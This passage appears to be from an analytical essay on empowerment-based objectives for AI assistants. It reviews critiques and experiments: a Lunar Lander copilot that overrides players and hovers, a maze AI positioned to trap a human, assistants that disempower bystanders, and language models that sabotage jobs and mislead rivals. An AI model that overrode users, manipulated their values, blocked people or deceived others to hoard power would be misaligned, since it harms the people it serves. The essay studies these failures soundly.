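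The train ticket example shows the limits of this argument. Eight people in the same city each want to live in a different one of the other eight cities, and none of them has a ticket. Each has reason to get one first, and an AI that maximized their options would help. Once they have their tickets, each would leave at once, and the more patient they are, the more they gain by going, since they will enjoy their new city for longer. But the plan that maximizes options is to stay put, which suits none of them. The two sides of Cannell's formula therefore give the same first step but different second steps, even as $\beta$ approaches 1.

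Charlie Steiner made this objection in a comment on the essay. He wrote that an AI whose only goal is for a person to be powerful has no stake in what the person would use the power for, and would oppose its use because that might spend it. The AI would have reason to persuade the person to want power as an end in itself, or to rewrite the person's mind so that they do. A kind person and a sadist would end up wanting the same thing. Steiner compares this to rivers flowing into one ocean, where the water keeps no trace of its source.

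Cannell accepted part of this, namely that empowerment always favours the long term and that people also have short-term wants, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home. He would have the AI learn people's short-term values directly, which he expects to be much easier than learning their long-term ones, and use empowerment only for the long term. In a comment on *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment* (2022), he wrote that people want to "spend" some of their options periodically. He also suggested giving the AI a discount rate like a person's, so that it would give up some later options for earlier ones.

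Discounting alone does not solve the problem, because a trip that ends all the traveller's options gets no reward for options at any time. Adding learned values can solve it, but somebody then has to decide how much one bit of empowerment is worth, because neither the person's short-term values nor the definition of empowerment determines this. Suppose the AI counts the person's enjoyment over the next 30 days and adds 3.17 bits if the ticket is still unused at the end. It will recommend the trip only if a day in the new city is worth more than about 0.11 bits.

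Cannell also replied that most apparent spending converts one kind of power into another, as when somebody pays for an evening with friends and strengthens a friendship. This is often true, but the AI would then approve of the evening for the sake of the contacts and not the company. He further argued that an AI seeking to empower people would give them power over itself too, and so would have no reason to stop them pursuing their goals or to change their long-term values. Steiner answered that the details of the AI's design would determine whether it changed a person's goals or merely kept those goals from having any effect. He was also not reassured by the condition that the AI must preserve the person's identity, since the AI would look for the most powerful future being that still counted as the same person.

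Stephen Zhao, another commenter, asked where the long term begins. An AI that looks only a short way ahead has a myopic idea of empowerment, but one that looks too far ahead "always gets you to hoard more money" and never lets you spend it. A fixed cutoff produces odd cases on either side, and Zhao doubted that a flexible one would be easy to design. He also pointed out that people sometimes want to give up options for a while, like tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip or protesters who have themselves tied to a tree.

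Cannell replied that death limits how far ahead a person's empowerment extends. A known end date does weaken the reluctance to spend. If the last train leaves on day 30 and tickets are worthless afterwards, the traveller loses no future options by using a ticket that day. But an AI that maximizes options would have the traveller wait until day 30, and even then it would be indifferent between using the ticket and wasting it.

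### The copilot that kept hovering

Zhao's evidence came from an experiment with a reward much like the mixture Cannell recommends. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained software copilots to help people play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The player is rewarded for landing there and penalized for crashing, flying off the screen or running out of time.

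The copilot could change the player's commands. During training it earned reward for landing in the right place, but it could not see where that was and had to rely on the craft's motion and the player's last 20 commands. Du and colleagues added a second term to its reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much the player's empowerment counts. Computing true empowerment would have been too slow for a copilot that learns while somebody plays, so Du and colleagues instead simulated ten random sequences of actions from each state and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied.

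They tried coefficients from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players, and 0.001 worked best. With a simulated player that chose a wrong action 30% of the time, the copilot landed successfully in 30.7% of games, compared with 8.5% without the extra term. With a player that tended to repeat its last action, the extra term made almost no difference.

Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. Du and colleagues balanced the order in which people used the copilots so that practice wouldn't favour either one. On average, people landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that had the empowerment term. The copilot with the empowerment term slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer towards the flags, although some players noticed that they had less control over the side thrusters.

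When the coefficient was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A hovering craft can still go in many directions, while landing ends the game, so the copilot kept the player's options open by preventing the landing the player was attempting. Du and colleagues do not report how high the coefficient had to be or how often this happened, so the result shows that the failure is possible but not how easily it arises.

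Cannell saw this as a badly chosen setting in a game too short to show the long-term benefits of landing. He argued that in a more realistic version, the craft would have limited fuel, the crew would die if it ran out, and they could live for years after a safe landing. Landing would then be the best plan for empowerment. Zhao replied that the experiment still shows that maximizing human empowerment is not safe in itself.

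Cannell's version gives the copilot a reason to land only because it changes what landing leads to. If the crew had fewer options on the ground than in the air, the copilot would still hover until the fuel was almost gone. The argument also depends on a resource that runs down even if nobody uses it. It does not apply to money in a safe account or a ticket that never expires, because waiting uses up neither, and a longer horizon gives no reason to stop waiting.

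The substitute measure may also have contributed to the hovering. It recorded how far the craft could move under random actions rather than how much the player could influence it, so a copilot that ignored the player could still score well. A measure that accounted for the copilot's interference would penalize ignoring the player, but it would not necessarily favour landing, since a copilot could obey every command except the last few before touchdown.

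Another experiment in the same paper supports Cannell's idea of combining empowerment with learned goals. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, hemmed in by four blocks that only the assistant could move. One assistant tried to infer the person's destination from two candidates. When the right one was among them, the person always arrived, in 2.6 steps on average. When it was missing, the person arrived in only 55% of trials. Another assistant maximized the person's empowerment without guessing a destination. The person then arrived every time, but needed 4.8 steps.

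A later approach avoids giving the assistant a veto. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a language model to help people write text such as computer code. The model completes the longest stretch of text that it finds predictable enough, then stops. This saves the person from writing parts that involve hardly any choice and leaves the important design decisions to them.

### Power that no goal can use

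The lander shows that an assistant can protect options at the expense of a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a more general result about how a person's options relate to the person's goals. They suppose that a person has one of $N$ possible goals, all equally likely, and that the assistant does not know which. Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

$$B(s) \le I(G;\xi \mid s) \le I(A_h \to \xi \mid s) \le \mathcal{E}_h(s)$$

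The largest of the four quantities is the person's empowerment in state $s$, calculated for whole histories and taking the assistant's behaviour into account. The second largest is the directed information from the person's actual actions $A_h$ to the course of events $\xi$, which measures how much the person's behaviour influences what happens. The third is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal $G$ by watching what happens, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation. The smallest, $B$, is a minimum that they calculate from how likely the person is to achieve each possible goal.

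The first inequality holds because, if people usually get what they pursue, an observer can usually guess the goal from the outcome. Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts the rate of wrong guesses into a minimum number of bits that the outcome reveals about the goal. Suppose there are two goals, the person achieves whichever one they pursue 90% of the time, and failure looks the same in both cases. The minimum is then 0.53 bits. The outcome actually reveals 0.9 bits, so the person must have at least 0.9 bits of empowerment.

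The reasoning does not work in reverse. If somebody rewires the controls so that pursuing either goal brings about the other, an observer who knows about the rewiring still learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal, but the person never achieves it. High empowerment also does not guarantee that the outcome reveals the person's goal. With the board of idle toggles described earlier, the outcome reveals nothing about the goal because the person cannot pursue it.

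That board is one case of a general construction. Over $T$ steps, a board with $m$ toggles gives $T\log_2(m+1)$ bits of empowerment, while an interface that makes $N$ goals achievable gives $\log_2(NT+1)$. An assistant that maximizes empowerment picks the board whenever the board has more toggles than there are goals. Adding toggles or steps can make the board's lead arbitrarily large.

The theorem also limits how much power a person can use. Someone who pursues one of four goals without acting at random uses at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of influence, however much is available. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the unused remainder the capacity margin. An assistant that raised this person's empowerment from 9 bits to 90 would only increase this margin, because pursuing those goals would still use at most 2 bits.

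In random simulated environments with no idle toggles or rewired controls, the measures agreed better, but the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 58% of the environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of these measures would be a safe objective by itself.

### Counting achievable goals

The minimum $B$ comes from a measure of power proposed by Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. It asks how well a person could achieve each of many possible goals. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the person is in Rome. The person's capability $C^g(s)$ for goal $g$ is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the chance of reaching the goal, discounted by a factor $\gamma_h$ for each step of delay. The person's power is

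$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable achievement counts for more than a slim chance. Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$.

This measure improves on empowerment in two ways. First, idle toggles add nothing unless their settings are among the possible goals, though they would count again under a variant that Heitzig and Potham also consider, in which every state is a possible goal. Second, the calculation includes what the robot will do, so an option that the robot would block adds nothing. A robot that never let the traveller board a train would get no credit for the eight other cities.

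With either change, the robot still prefers that the last ticket go unused. Suppose each of the nine cities is a possible goal, $\gamma_h = 0.99$ and the robot will cooperate with any trip. Before leaving, the traveller has a power of $\log_2(1 + 8 \times 0.99^2) \approx 3.14$ bits. After the trip, the chosen city counts 1 instead of 0.98, and the other eight count zero. The traveller's power therefore falls to $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, almost the same loss as with ordinary empowerment.

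Heitzig and Potham recognize that a robot may delay an irreversible action because waiting leaves the person in control of the decision for longer. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal, lists both following orders and avoiding irreversible changes among the behaviours it should encourage. These two behaviours conflict when a person orders the robot to use the last ticket.

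They answer that the robot will obey eventually. If it never did, the person could not achieve the goal and would have had less power from the start. In their worked example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong instruction or confirmation 10% of the time. Before the person chooses, the robot commits to obeying after a certain number of confirmations. If any confirmation fails, the person starts again.

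| Confirmations | Person's capability for either goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.958 |

With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, the robot does best when it asks for confirmation once. One confirmation catches most mistakes, and the delay and failed confirmations that a second would add outweigh its benefit.

This is a good argument for asking before an irreversible action, but it does not show that a patient robot would let people spend what they have. The example assumes that the robot gives no weight to the person's power in later steps, but that weight is what would give it a reason to wait. The example also depends on a binding promise. Without one, the robot compares its actions by the power the person will have afterwards, so once the traveller has asked to leave, it may rate another day's delay above the trip. The robot would gain nothing by refusing forever, because the ticket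 would then be worthless under this measure, but it would still have a reason to keep delaying.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest that a robot could form beliefs about which goals the person has, and give those goals more weight. In the ticket example, this helps only if the robot is very confident or the measure discounts delayed goals heavily. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$ and $\zeta = 2$, the trip raises the traveller's weighted power only if the robot is more than 98% sure of the destination, assuming it considers the other eight cities equally likely. A goal the traveller could achieve tomorrow counts almost as much as one achieved today, so even a small chance of a different goal favours waiting. With $\gamma_h = 0.5$, a delayed goal counts for much less, and the robot needs to be only about 31% sure.

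## Competition for scarce resources

In one version of the shop, the agent could pay directly from the pile, so it had as many options with an empty purse as with a full one. This is true only if nobody else can take the coins. Suppose a rival has an even chance of taking the whole pile before the agent buys anything, and the agent observes both its goods and whether the pile is gone. The agent's five-step empowerment then drops from 4.39 bits to 2.20 if its purse is empty, but stays at 4.39 if it already holds five coins. Taking those five coins therefore raises its empowerment by 2.20 bits, whereas it made no difference without the rival.

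A sixth coin still gives the agent no additional options. If the pile holds a hundred coins and the rival is another option-maximizer with the same horizon, each takes at most five, leaving at least ninety. Two agents rewarded for the size of their stock would compete for the whole pile.

Rivals can remove this limit if the agent's stock drains over time. An agent that used one unit of energy per step needed only a small reserve as long as sunlight replaced what it used. If a rival might block the sunlight, the agent may have to live off its reserve, and every extra unit would keep its options open a little longer.

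The limit also disappears if the rival could use the coins to interfere. If the rival needs only one coin to have the shop closed, the agent has a reason to take all hundred, even though it can spend only five. Keeping the rival away from the pile would work just as well.

### What one agent's use denies to others

Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Coins and fuel are rival, unlike knowledge. A doorway that only one robot can stand in is also rival, even though nobody can store it or use it up.

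An agent may still have a reason to keep knowledge from others if they could use it to interfere. Suppose an agent has the password to a shop's system and can set a price to either of two values, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If somebody else logs in half the time and resets the price to one of the two values at random, the price differs from the agent's choice a quarter of the time, and the agent's empowerment falls to 0.19 bits. The agent could regain the full bit by changing the password. If the other person only looked at the prices, the agent would lose no empowerment by sharing the password.

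### Other agents as noise

In the password example, the agent loses control because it can't predict what the other person will do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* builds this effect into the calculation by treating everybody else's actions as noise in each agent's channel. In the simplest case, this adds a term $I$, the noise from other agents, to the formula for a noisy channel:

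$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{P}{N+I}\right)$$

As before, $P$ is the strength of the agent's own actions and $N$ is the background noise. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 4/15 of the strength of each agent's actions reaches the other agent as noise.

| Strength of agent A | Strength of agent B | A's empowerment | B's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15N$ | B is absent | 2.00 bits | – |
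| $15N$ | $15N$ | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| $75N$ | $15N$ | 2.00 bits | 0.39 bits |
| $75N$ | $75N$ | 1.10 bits | 1.10 bits |

A loses one bit when B arrives. A can recover it by becoming five times as strong, but this leaves B with less. If B then does the same, both end up with barely more than they had before. However strong they both become, neither can exceed 1.12 bits, yet each would always gain by becoming stronger. This is an arms race, and if strength depends on fuel or money, it gives both agents a reason to keep acquiring them. A wall between the agents would restore both to 2 bits without making either stronger.

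Only unpredictable behaviour counts as noise. An agent that can predict exactly what its neighbour will do can allow for it and lose nothing, so it can gain by confining the neighbour, controlling it or reaching an agreement with it. Belikov suggests that agents may implicitly divide their territory so that each has something of its own to control.

He also points out that other agents can be a source of empowerment. Suppose one agent can send any of eight messages, and another reliably gives a different reply to each. The sender then has 3 bits of empowerment, which it would lose if the other agent disappeared or refused to answer. Belikov suggests such refusals might happen when energy is short.

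### Linked pendulums and a divided flock

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* also reports simulations of agents with this reward. In one, two pendulums each have a motor at the hinge, and an elastic tendon links their tips. Each agent observes only its own angle and looks 1.3 seconds ahead.

When both agents maximized their own empowerment and one had a much stronger motor, the stronger agent tended to swing its pendulum upright and keep it there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could stand upright together, but each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent did.

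In another version, the agent on the right maximized the empowerment of the agent on the left. The left pendulum could then get upright with a motor that was too weak to do so when each agent maximized its own empowerment.

The second experiment has a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. Without further control, they soon all head the same way, and each loses influence over its own direction. When every agent maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100, one agent was the leader and all the others maximized its empowerment. The leader moved against the rest, which lined up with one another and gave up much of their own freedom to turn.

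Neither world contains anything to gather or use up, so these agents compete for control rather than resources. The pendulum experiment does not show why the stronger agent dominates. Being upright gives it more control over its own angle, but holding its neighbour down may also reduce the noise it receives.

### Two agents in a maze

Earlier experiments used POWER, the average value an agent could obtain from a state across many goals. Edouard Harris and colleagues began a 2022 series of gridworld studies with a single agent in a maze. The agent's POWER was highest at the nearest junctions when it was short-sighted and near the middle of the maze when it was far-sighted. If many agents value the same few central cells, they might compete for them.

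Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, then put two agents in a maze with 31 open cells. One represents a human and learns the best policy for each of many random goals. The other represents a powerful AI and learns afterwards, while the human's policy stays fixed. Its goals are also random and are unrelated to the human's.

Across all the positions the two agents could occupy, their POWERs were negatively correlated. Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even when the agents could pass through each other. The correlation was −0.54 for short-sighted agents and −0.32 for far-sighted ones. Harris and Suo call this negative correlation misalignment by default.

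However, part of the conflict comes from how the goals are defined. Each goal gives a random reward to every combination of the two agents' positions, so the human's reward depends on where the AI stands. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and the agents could move through each other, neither could affect the other's POWER.

When the agents could not share a cell, the correlation for short-sighted agents weakened to −0.45, because both had less POWER when next to each other and so preferred to keep apart. For far-sighted agents, it strengthened from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. Signs of this appeared fairly abruptly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

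Being able to block the exit was valuable to the AI for many of its goals, but the AI did not necessarily block it most of the time. The human's policy was fixed before the AI began to learn, so the human could not adapt. The AI's advantage came from its position in the maze, which contained nothing for it to accumulate.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases one person's options can reduce somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using five-by-five grids with walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. One kind of assistant maximizes the user's effective empowerment, and another tries to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither considers the bystander's options.

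Yang and colleagues say an assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves the bystander with less influence over its own future position than an assistant acting at random would. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant can do | Disempowers the bystander when maximizing the user's empowerment | Disempowers the bystander when pursuing the user's inferred goal |
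|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant could have freed it by moving a box but never did.

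The last row is surprising if other agents are noise. Freezing the bystander should make the user's future more predictable, so an assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment seems to have a reason to do it. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because it already expected random movement when it calculated the user's empowerment, while the other assistant treated the movement as interference.

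Their method may also have hidden the benefit of freezing. It estimates how much the user's first action reveals about where the user will be three steps later, assuming that everyone, including the user, moves at random in between. With so much randomness, removing the bystander's random movement might hardly change the score. The comparison is also lenient, because an assistant acting at random would presumably sometimes freeze the bystander too.

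In a further test, the assistant maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The designer also has to decide how much each person's options should count.

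### Language models that earn energy

The agents in these experiments compete for space and control. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) instead gave five language models energy that they could store, use and give away. The models use energy whenever they write text, including their reasoning, and larger models use more per word. A model that runs out of energy stops until another model donates some.

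Each simulated day, a model can attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing. The jobs are multiple-choice exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and models that solve the same one split the reward. Models are instructed to stay active and maximize their own energy in the competitive setting, and to maximize the group's total in the cooperative setting.

To test scarcity, Hansen and colleagues cut the number of jobs from twelve a day to six. In the competitive setting, the three smaller models still stayed active for all 30 days in every run, and earned between 1.16 and 1.48 units for each unit they spent. The two larger models ran out of units after an average of nine and seven days. No model donated anything. Models chose the same job about 17 times per run, up from 13.

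The cooperative instruction changed this behaviour even though jobs were just as scarce. One small model used 24% of its turns to donate energy and ran out of energy itself in three of the five runs, though it never ran out in the competitive setting.

In a separate experiment, a model could spend 10 units of energy to make one job worthless to everyone. Only one model did so, four times, all in the competitive setting. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill, because sabotage also used up a turn in which the model could have earned between 200 and 800 units. Harming a rival earned the model no energy, so even a model that maximized only its own energy would usually have done a job instead.

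Before each day's decisions, the models recommended actions to one another, so they could try to talk a rival into a bad choice without using up a turn. In the competitive setting, they more often recommended the same job to several others while planning to do something else themselves, and they sometimes asked their rivals for donations.

Hansen and colleagues ran each setting only five times, with small models far weaker than today's best, so other models might behave differently. The experiment also tests an objective of accumulating resources rather than one of keeping options open. The competitive instruction makes every extra unit of energy worth having, even if the model can't do anything new with it. A model that keeps earning energy is therefore following its instructions, and its behaviour doesn't show whether it would gather energy to keep its options open.

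An option-based version could keep the same rules but reward each model for the number of different sets of jobs it would have enough units to attempt over the next five days. If a model never used more than 500 units a day, 2,500 units would be enough to keep all of these options open. Any further earning would need another explanation, such as a longer planning horizon or the risk that a rival might take the remaining jobs.
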